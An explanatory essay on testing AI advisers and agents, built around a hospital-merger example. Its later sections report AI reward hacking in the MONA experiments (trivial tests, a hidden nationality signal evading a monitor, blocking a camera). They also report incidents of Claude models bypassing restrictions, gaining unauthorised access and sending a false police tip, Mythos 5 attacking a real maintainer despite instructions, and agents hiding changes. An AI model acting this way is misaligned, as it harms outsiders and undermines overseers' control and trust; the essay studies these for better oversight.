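*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) created this comparison for AI research agents. Each agent read one of seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments to test whether an idea deserved a larger study. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold that the result had to pass and gave the probability that it would pass. It also ranked the five experiments. Six models, working both alone and in teams, produced 83 sets, or 415 experiments. Separate AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each. Three AI auditors then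 ranked the experiments in each set by research value.

The experiment that an agent ranked top was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of skill at choosing, because the top-ranked experiment beat the one that the agent wrote down first by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down obvious follow-up experiments first, and in 47% of the sets they ranked the first one top.

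A much simpler rule picked experiments about as well as the agents did. Kanke could find this out only by also running the experiments that the agents had ranked lower. The agents' first choices included many worthwhile experiments, but the results from those alone would not have shown how well the simpler rule did.

The study also shows why an adviser shouldn't define its own success. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold for success at a difference of 5 percentage points, and passed. The fourth set it at 8 points and failed, although reviewers thought all four results supported the same idea. An assessor who counted passes would have marked down the agent that chose the stricter test.

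The agents' forecasts were better than a simple base rate, with an average Brier score of 0.192 against 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well. The hours an agent spent reading code and searching the literature did not measurably improve its forecasts.

These findings have large gaps. AI models supplied every judgement of value, two of the three auditors were also among the models tested, and no people did the task for comparison. The confidence interval is consistent with a real advantage of up to 15 points. Agents might also choose more carefully if their rankings determined which experiments ran.

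A set of five experiments cost about $15 when an agent worked alone and $24 when a team did, so the 83 sets cost roughly $1,600, not counting the judging. Few decisions outside software are this cheap to repeat. The authority can't both merge its hospitals and keep them separate, but it could try two designs of the night rota in alternate months, as long as one month's rota doesn't affect the next month's results.

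### Experts and models on the same problems

Another way to use real results is to give people and models the same problem and run the experiments that each proposes. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* with eight problems in AI research and development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard. Experts and models described each experiment without writing any code, and the same AI coding agent implemented it and reported the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

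Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by comparing how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed ÷ hours the model needed

If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier often varied by orders of magnitude between problems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

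This seems to conflict with the test by Baig and colleagues, in which most models did little better than chance at picking the research proposals that experienced researchers preferred. But the tests ask for different kinds of judgement:

| Test | What the model decides | Results it sees along the way | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two proposals is better | None | Agreeing with experienced researchers | Best model 60%, other researchers 77%, guessing 50% |
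| Kanke | Which of its own five experiments is most worth running | None | Picking the one that AI auditors value most afterwards | Agents 38%, experiment written first about 35%, random pick 20% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiment to run next on a set problem | A score after each experiment | Reaching a good score with little computing | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the experts |

The largest difference is probably feedback. In TasteVal, a bad idea uses some computing time and gets a low score, and the model can then try something else. A model can do very well this way without being good at predicting which ideas will work. Baig and colleagues' models had one chance to choose and never saw a result. Kanke's agents, which were built on six models including Opus 5.5, also had to choose before seeing any results.

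TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn had already decided what was worth solving and how to score it, while the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had to judge how important each proposal was. A model that disagrees with researchers may be right. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested, which may explain part of the gap.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that gave quick feedback. Scoring usually took under ten minutes and had little random noise. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the problems. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not worked under the same restriction, so the lower figure is biased against the model. Still, one would expect a model to do worse without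 feedback.

AI models showed some weaknesses even when feedback came quickly. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 model submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature.

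The health authority could therefore take TasteVal as a reason to let an AI system improve its ambulance schedules, where it can score each version against last year's emergency calls within minutes. The result is much weaker evidence about AI advice on the merger, where the adviser makes one recommendation and gets no score.

### Strategy in a simulator

If a decision is impractical to try in the real world, an assessor can build a simulator of the situation, let the adviser make its choices there, and then rerun it with other choices. Each run takes little effort, but checking whether the simulator behaves like the world takes much more, and many simulators are never checked.

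*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, an exercise business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years, each year setting prices, forecasting sales, and dividing a research budget between an established type of battery, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. The researchers also had the results of 249 MBA students for context.

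The best performers were fairly small models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which beat the students' average. Later and supposedly stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the students. These later models made good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. All of the models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the reasons for it.

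One cause is the simulator's rules. Around the fourth year, foreign competition always cuts sales of the old battery. Early and steady investment in the new battery leads to rapid growth once the battery reaches a certain quality. A cautious player can't get the best result, because whoever wrote the exercise wanted to teach students not to be cautious in this situation. The students were also taking a course that covered the idea. In real markets, many promising technologies fail, and a simulator in which the new battery sometimes failed might well have favoured GPT-5.

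The ranking also depends on the weights in the score. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new battery, and another scores 0.6 for each. With equal weights, the second model ranks higher, with 0.60 against 0.43. If profit counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the first ranks higher, with 0.76 against 0.60. Allen and McDonald recommend reading the combined score alongside the three results behind it.

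Nobody had told the models which of these results to pursue. When the researchers asked them to focus on the new battery, GPT-5 did slightly better, but o3-mini overspent on it and did much worse. Some of the apparent difference in strategic ability may therefore have arisen because the models guessed different aims for the exercise.

### Checking a simulator against real results

A simulator deserves more trust if it has already predicted real results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outcomes of AI experiments that researchers had already run. The 2,653 experiments had taken 171,862 hours of computing, so a model that could predict such results would save a lot of money.

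When the main model was given no records of past experiments, its predicted order had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual order. Records of other experiments in the same setting raised this to 0.77. Records from different settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five systems.

Predictions based on past records can also be wrong. A simple statistical method that looked up similar past experiments once predicted that a change to a training algorithm would help, because most similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the system already used that algorithm, and the change made it worse. A simulator of hospital mergers could easily make the same mistake if it learned from regions where neither hospital had a night specialist and the authority then applied it to a region where one already did.

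The authority can check parts of a simulator in this way, but not a simulator of the whole decision, because it will never have thousands of mergers to learn from. For example, a model of ambulance journeys should reproduce last year's journey times before anyone uses it to estimate next year's.

For the parts it can't check, the authority can ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the simulator assumes that a fully staffed night rota prevents 12 deaths a year and that longer journeys cause 6. If the merged hospital fills the rota on a share s of nights, the number of lives saved each year is

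12s − 6

The merger saves 6 lives a year if the rota is always full and none if it is full half the time. If the rota is full less often than that, more people die with the merger than without it. The recommendation therefore depends on how often the hospital will fill the rota. The calculation doesn't estimate this, but ward managers are likely to know more about it than about the merger as a whole. The calculation still doesn't account for anything the simulator leaves out.

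### Backtests and leaked answers

A backtest uses past decisions instead of a simulator. The assessor gives the adviser only the information that was available at the time of a decision, then compares its advice with what happened. Backtests cost little to run and cover real decisions, including ones whose results took ten years to arrive.

The main danger with AI advisers is leakage, which means that the model has already seen the answer in its training data. Suppose a model remembers how 40 of 100 past mergers turned out and tosses a coin on the other 60. If L is the share it remembers and a is its accuracy on the rest, its score will be

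L + (1 − L) × a = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

An assessor who saw 70% would think the model had useful judgement, when it had none.

One defence is to disguise the case. Before running Back Bay Battery, Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company, its products and its markets, and rewrote the background briefing. They also asked six models how to win the exercise. Four gave accurate descriptions when the question used its real name, but none gave a useful answer when it used the invented name, "EnergyCo".

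That check is weaker than it looks, because no model would recognise an invented name on its own. A model might still recognise the exercise from the rest of the disguised briefing, which includes an old battery, a new battery and three groups of customers. A better check would be to show models the whole briefing and ask them which exercise it is. Hospital mergers would be even harder to disguise, because the number of beds, the distance between the sites and the year may be enough to identify them.

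The safer option is to use only decisions whose results became known after the model's training ended. In a comment on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a reader proposes this for AI research. DiffPure defends AI systems against attack, and a later method, DiffAttack, gets past it. The reader would take a model whose training ended just after DiffPure came out, ask it how to beat DiffPure, and have a judge compare its ideas with DiffAttack. But the judge would mark down a different idea for not resembling the one researchers tried, even if it would have worked just as well.

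Recent decisions also have only short-term results. If a model finished training six months ago, an assessor can test it fairly on six months of outcomes, but the authority needs to know about outcomes over ten years. To test advice on ten-year outcomes without leakage, the assessor would need either a model that has seen nothing written in the past decade or results that nobody has published.

The person who writes up an old case for a backtest may also unintentionally give away the outcome. Someone who knows that a merger failed because nobody would work nights is much more likely to mention the rota. Even without any leakage, a backtest can score only the adviser's forecasts for the option that people chose, not its recommendation.

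## Judging long runs of agent actions

The hospital adviser only writes a memo, and people decide what to do about it. AI agents also carry out work themselves, sometimes over weeks or months, and an assessor then has to judge hundreds of actions that depend on one another.

Suppose the health authority's two hospitals keep patient records in different systems. An AI agent has from 1 March to 31 August to move everything into a new one. On the last day it checks that the new system has a record for every patient on its list, and the check passes. The agent could still have made any of these errors:

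| Date | Step | Error | When it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Links patients who appear in both systems | Joins two people with the same name and date of birth | When one of them next sees a doctor, perhaps years later |
| 2 April | Signs a three-year contract with the new supplier | Overlooks a large fee for taking the data out again | When the contract ends, three years later |
| 20 May | Converts drug doses to common units | Makes some doses ten times too high | When a pharmacist queries a prescription, probably by late June |
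| 12 July | Turns off allergy warnings to speed up copying | Never turns them back on | When someone notices a missed warning, perhaps in October |
| 31 August | Deletes the old databases | Destroys scanned letters that it had not copied | When a doctor asks for one, perhaps the next spring |

Probably only the dosing error would come to light before the run ends. The final check can't reveal that two patients' records were merged, because its list comes from the agent's own work in March. It would also miss the lost allergy warnings, which are a side effect, because it covers only the task of moving records. The contract limits what anyone can do for the next three years. Whether deleting the databases is sensible or disastrous depends on what the agent copied earlier, so nobody can judge that step alone.

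High marks for individual steps can mislead too. If a run has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a run without errors is

0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37

Some errors are harmless and the agent may correct others, but an assessor who saw only the 99.5% would be far too confident.

### Scoring the result or the steps

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun described the choice between supervising an AI system by its results or by its steps. They were writing for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. Outcome-based systems learn from final results, while process-based systems break a task into steps that people understand, and people supervise the reasoning at each step.

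One example is an AI business adviser. A developer could train it on the returns from hiring decisions and product launches, teaching it to choose whatever looks good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools to examine them thoroughly. A mixed version would use predicted long-term results only to choose between actions that look about equally good.

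Process supervision is attractive where results are missing. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought also argues that a capable system trained on results will eventually find ways to make the measurements look good, for instance by tampering with sensors.

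One reader of the post doubted that developers would stick to process supervision, because they would face strong pressure to tune every part of a system for the final score. Another thought that people's limited time for supervision might be better used to specify the outcome.

The second objection is partly right about the migration. Adding "every scanned letter opens in the new system" to the final check would probably catch more problems than spending the same hour reading the agent's logs. But anyone who read the contract on 2 April could find a fee that falls due in three years, which no result available in August could reveal.

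### Training on approval instead of results

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sometimes the agent finds a way to earn reward that its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary training encourages this because it favours the action that maximises

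reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

The method they propose, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be:

reward for this step + overseer's approval

The agent can still learn steps that help only much later, but only if the overseer can tell in advance that they should help. Deciding whether to approve a step may take a lot of work. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that during training the approval could come from a prediction market or even a whole research project.

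The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs, models trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. They earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but did better on those tests.

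In another setting, the model judged loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 under both kinds of training.

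The ordinarily trained model still scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same income left very little to spare. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced this model's score but had little effect on the MONA model's. The researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still used the hidden signal. The monitor therefore probably did not cause the model to use the signal, although it failed to detect it.

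The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that pushed in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while one that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 25 steps would earn 1.75. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

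The approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the trained model learned to sway that decision with its tone, and the reward hacking returned. Seeing the outcome can help when raters judge a single answer, because it removes the reward for misleading them. Liang and colleagues found that a shopping chatbot became more honest when customers rated it after seeing the outcome. Over many steps, though, an agent may be able to interfere with the outcome that the rater sees, so rewarding good outcomes also rewards the interference.

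MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. The evidence is limited, since the language-model experiments had only two steps and used an old model.

### Good steps that look wrong

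In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder. The move, known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on human approval would have had great difficulty learning to play it, because the people rating its moves would have marked it down.

The rules of Go settle who wins, so AlphaGo's designers could safely reward a strategy that nobody understood. In most other work, a step the overseer doesn't understand may be a discovery, a mistake or a way to score well without doing the work well. Suppose the migration agent proposes 20 steps whose purpose the authority's staff can't see. Two would each save $100,000 and the other 18 would each waste $5,000. Approving all 20 would gain $110,000, and rejecting every puzzling step would forgo that gain. But if one of the 18 would instead corrupt the records and cost $2 million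 to repair, approving them all would lose about $1.9 million.

For steps it can't undo, the authority could require an explanation it understands, and it could let the agent try other steps on a copy of the data without one. It would still lose some good irreversible steps, but far fewer good steps overall than if it required an explanation for every step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first.

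### Automatic scores and human review

The trivial programming tests suggest a problem with automatic scoring in general. Automatic tests take little effort to run, but an agent can pass them with work that nobody would use, especially if it helped write the tests. Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks suggest the same problem, since even the models with the highest benchmark scores fell short of the standard for employees. But those benchmarks scored different work, so the results don't measure how much an automatic score and a human reviewer would disagree about the same piece of work.

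The authority can measure that gap on its own agent. Suppose the migration consists of 200 separate jobs, such as moving the records of one clinic, and 150 pass the automatic check. Staff examine 30 of the 150, chosen at random, and would accept 18. The estimated number of usable jobs is

150 × 18/30 = 90

so the success rate is about 45%, not 75%. With only 30 examined, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 117. Staff should also look at some jobs that failed, because a rigid check may reject good work. And since reviewers miss faults too, the authority should treat even 90 with some caution.

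### How long harm can stay hidden

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one had a police form. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

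Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice a message that was false from the start, and the police learned of it after 81 days. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached investigators.

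Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and several others. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. In most of these cases, Claude could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Scoring Claude on whether it finished the task could therefore have rewarded the behaviour.

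More serious actions have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found three, but it left out a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this group only in August, while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case in it, dating from January. It then ran a simple scan over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases as severe.

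An assessor can estimate the delay to expect from regular reviews. If reviews take place every R days and each has a chance c of noticing a given problem, the average delay is

R × (1/c − 1/2)

If monthly reviews always catch a problem, it goes undetected for an average of 15 days. If they catch it half the time, the average is 45 days. The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the problem, which may not hold. For example, repeating Anthropic's first search on the same 141,000 transcripts would never have found the fourth case.

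Reading a handful of logs is not enough either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Someone who read five of the 43 runs at random would have had a 29% chance of missing all nine.

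Testing before release can't remove the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that long runs on a live network are hard to test in a short time. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only during later, monitored internal use.

### Checks before, during and after a run

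The authority could organise its checks on the migration as follows:

1. **Mark the irreversible steps before the run.** Here these include signing the contract and deleting the databases. A list of forbidden actions will have gaps, as the police form shows, so the agent should also stop and ask before any unlisted action that reaches people or systems outside the authority.
2. **Require a recorded prediction at each marked step.** Before the deletion, the agent might write that all 212,000 scanned letters will open in the new system. It should also describe what would show that the step had been a mistake.
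3. **Inspect the changed records as well as the agent's report.** Staff compare records in the new system with the originals, and read the contract itself instead of the agent's summary.
4. **Schedule a later review, and keep a way back until then.** If the review is on 30 November, the old databases should survive until December.

The third check is needed because an agent's account of its work may be wrong or misleading. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Reading an agent's reasoning may not help if the agent describes a harmful step there as acceptable.

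Random inspection finds common errors much more easily than rare ones. If 2% of doses are wrong, 100 randomly chosen records will include at least one wrong dose about 87% of the time. If only one patient in 10,000 now shares a record with a stranger, a sample of that size will miss the problem 99% of the time. Staff would be more likely to find it by checking every pair of patients with the same name and date of birth.

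With these checks, the authority could find the contract fee on 2 April, the wrong links in March and the wrong doses on 21 May. Staff would find the missing letters before the deletion, when they tested the agent's prediction. Nobody had listed turning off the allergy warnings as irreversible, so that error might go unnoticed until the November review. The authority would find it sooner if it compared the system's settings before and after each week's work.

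### Replaying a run with different facts

A developer can often return an agent to an earlier point in its work, change a fact in its information and watch what it does. This shows how the agent's behaviour depends on that fact, but it can't show how the rest of the world would have turned out, such as how the region would have fared over the next ten years without the merger.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used this method after the tests at the UK AI Security Institute. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project while describing the project's maintainer as part of the simulation. The investigators wanted to know whether better information would have stopped the attack.

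Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before a key step and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue while another model simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

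After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some the gap almost disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

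An assessor therefore can't find out by asking an agent what it will do. A test that finds no completed attacks can also mislead. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 completed an attack. Judging by their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles. So GPT-5.5 might behave worse where an attack was easier.

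The main weakness of replay is that a model may notice it. In the wider test, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had improved or had got better at recognising tests. The researchers still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model believes it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had believed this while attacking a real person.

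The authority could use a milder version on its migration agent. It could restore the agent to its state on 30 August, add a note that 4,000 letters exist only in the old databases, and let it continue on a copy. If the agent deletes the databases anyway, the authority should not give it access to the originals. If the agent stops before deleting them in all 25 reruns, it could still have as much as an 11% chance of deleting them, so someone should check for the letters before approving the real deletion.

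## When people disagree about what counts as success

Everyone at the health authority would call it a failure if the migration agent deleted 4,000 letters that existed nowhere else, but they may never agree on whether the merger succeeded, even after ten years of results. A single score for the merger can hide three kinds of dispute, and more data would settle only one of them.

### Facts, measures and values

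A factual dispute is about what happened or would have happened, such as how many deaths the merger prevented. In a measurement dispute, people share a goal but disagree about how to measure it. Suppose 900 residents die of heart attacks and strokes in the ten years after the merger, 800 in hospital and 100 before reaching it. Without the merger, 930 would have died in hospital and 30 before reaching it. The merger saved 60 lives if the authority counts every death, but 130 if it counts only deaths in hospital. A value dispute is about which goals matter and how much, such as whether saving 60 lives justifies longer journeys for thousands of people.

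Waiting helps only with factual disputes, and not with all of those, because we usually can't find out what would have happened otherwise. Oregon provides a well-known exception. In 2008 the state had too few places in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so it allocated them by lottery, which amounted to a randomised trial. Researchers led by Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that after about two years, insurance had cut the share of people who screened positive for depression by about nine percentage points and had nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. They found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar.

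People still disagree about whether the expansion worked. Critics say that a health programme should improve physical health, and supporters reply that insurance exists to protect people from ruinous bills. The Oregon trial was too small to rule out modest improvements in blood pressure, so a larger one could settle part of the dispute. People could still disagree about whether blood pressure after two years is a good measure of health, and about how much a state should pay to keep people out of debt.

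Disputes about values can end, usually through negotiation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics objected that this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. More transplant records could not have resolved these objections. The process took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, and it produced a formula that weighed ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula.

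### Finding where the ranking changes

The authority can keep the three disputes apart as follows:

1. List the outcomes that people care about, including those that only opponents of the merger have raised, and agree on how to measure each one.
2. Have the AI system forecast every outcome under every option.
3. Leave the weights to the people entitled to set them, such as an elected board that has heard from residents.
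4. Report the weights at which the best option changes.

Suppose the forecasts give these scores out of 100:

| Option | Survival | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the hospitals | 70 | 40 |
| Keep both | 60 | 80 |

If survival has a weight of w and access has the rest, merging scores 70w + 40(1 − w) and keeping both scores 60w + 80(1 − w). The two are equal when

w = access gap ÷ (access gap + survival gap) = 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.8

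Merging is therefore the better choice only if survival gets more than 0.8 of the weight. Board members whose weights for survival range from 0.5 to 0.75 disagree about values but should all vote to keep both hospitals. If their weights range from 0.7 to 0.9, they should vote differently, and no forecast from the adviser can settle the disagreement.

The threshold also depends on the forecasts. If the correct survival score for merging is 75, the threshold falls to 0.73, and if it is 65, the threshold rises to 0.89. The authority should report that range as well as the 0.8.

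The threshold also depends on the choice of scales. If the same difference in journeys counted for 20 points instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 0.67, although nothing about the hospitals had changed. An adviser that designs the scales can therefore influence the decision without changing the weights. Using natural units makes this influence harder. If the 10 points of survival stand for six deaths a year, and the 40 points of access stand for forty extra minutes for 5,000 people, the board can ask whether preventing those deaths is worth the longer journeys. Some views can't be expressed as a weight. A resident who thinks nobody should live more than an hour from an emergency department wants a limit, which the authority can apply before it compares scores.

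The authority can also use this calculation to test the adviser, by giving it these scores with a survival weight of 0.7 and then 0.9. The recommendation should switch from keeping both hospitals to merging them. If the adviser recommends the merger both times, it is using its own weights.

### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

Robin Hanson's futarchy, in which conditional markets choose policies, depends on the same separation. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he described democracy as a way of combining people's values and their information. He thinks it handles information badly and wants to replace only that part.

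The plan needs a measure of welfare that voters can accept. In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that finding one is not very hard, because we can usually tell a rich, satisfied nation from a poor, miserable one after the fact. He thinks GDP may be good enough, and that elected representatives could improve on it by including things like health, leisure and inequality.

That argument works better for large differences than for small ones. A prosperous country ranks above a destitute one on almost any sensible measure. But two competent plans for the same region may each do better on a different goal, and then which plan ranks higher can depend on the measure chosen. The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs don't separate so easily, and the merger gives his view some support.

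One difficulty is that people's weights already reflect their beliefs about facts. A villager may give access a high weight because she thinks long journeys kill people. If the survival forecast already includes deaths on the road, using her weight counts those deaths twice. The authority can reduce this problem by showing people the forecasts before asking for their weights.

A measure of success can also include the decision being judged. Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, lets the definition of welfare include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. The authority could then count closing a town's emergency department as a harm, whatever happens to the patients. This is fair to people who object on principle. But if the penalty for closure is large enough, the vote on values rules out the merger regardless of what forecasters predict.

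Much of the political argument would probably move from the policy to the choice of measure, because each side can work out which measure favours it. That is still an improvement if it stops people from distorting the forecasts to suit their side. The authority can also calculate the result under every measure that a sizeable group proposes. If merging gives the better result under all of them, people don't need to agree on which measure is best.

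### When traders dispute the result

Someone also has to decide what the measure shows. Prediction markets make such decisions every day, with a lot of money at stake. On Polymarket, anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to challenge it by posting a bond of the same size. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that too, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on the result after a day or two of debate. Polymarket's *Resolution* also provides for a rare 50–50 ruling, under which every contract pays $0.50. Traders challenge about 1.5% of the proposals made through UMA's system, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

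One of these votes, in June 2026, led losing traders to threaten a lawsuit. They had bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. Just before the deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. It promised an immediate and permanent end to military operations, but committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Critics said nobody had formally signed it until 17 June. The token holders ruled that the two countries had agreed to a permanent peace deal by the deadline. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* puts the trading at $479 million across all the deadlines, including $177 million for 15 June.

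According to one losing trader's analysis, seven large holders had 50.3% of the voting power and all voted yes. Some voters also seem to have had bets on the question. This is a poor way to settle a dispute, but it doesn't show that the ruling was wrong. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the voting power was behind yes partway through the vote, so the smaller holders were mostly voting yes too. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the ruling was right, because UMA's system penalises votes for the losing answer, which rewards people for matching one another.

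Wording alone can change a result even when people agree about the event. Reports that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had been killed emerged on 28 February 2026. Four platforms had open questions about whether he would leave office, and Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, compares them:

| Platform | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Will he be out of office by a set date? | Paid the last price before his death |
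| Polymarket | Will he be out by 28 February? | Traders disputed whether there was a "consensus of credible reporting" in time |
| Gemini | Will he remain in office through 31 March? | No |
| PredictIt | Will he vacate the office by 1 May? | Yes |

Kalshi's rules included an exception for death from the start, but many traders expected the market to resolve to yes. The company said it had refunded all fees and net losses, although some traders disputed this. It then added the exception to its general rulebook. If the last price seems unfair, an Outcome Review Committee makes a binding decision, according to the contract terms that InGame quotes. Kalshi doesn't put such cases to a vote of token holders.

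### What a disputed ruling does to a score

A claim such as "the merger succeeded" would cause far more trouble than "permanent peace deal" did. But a dispute over even a fairly precise claim can distort an adviser's record. Suppose the adviser gave the claim a 90% chance of coming true. The squared-error penalty is 0.01 if the ruling is yes and 0.81 if it is no. In a record of 20 forecasts, the ruling changes the average penalty by 0.04, more than twice the 0.017-point lead superforecasters once had over the best AI systems on ForecastBench.

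Better wording may prevent fewer disputes than one would hope. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time about whether a question had been disputed, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports, not from unclear rules. But the models may have been bad at spotting unclear rules.

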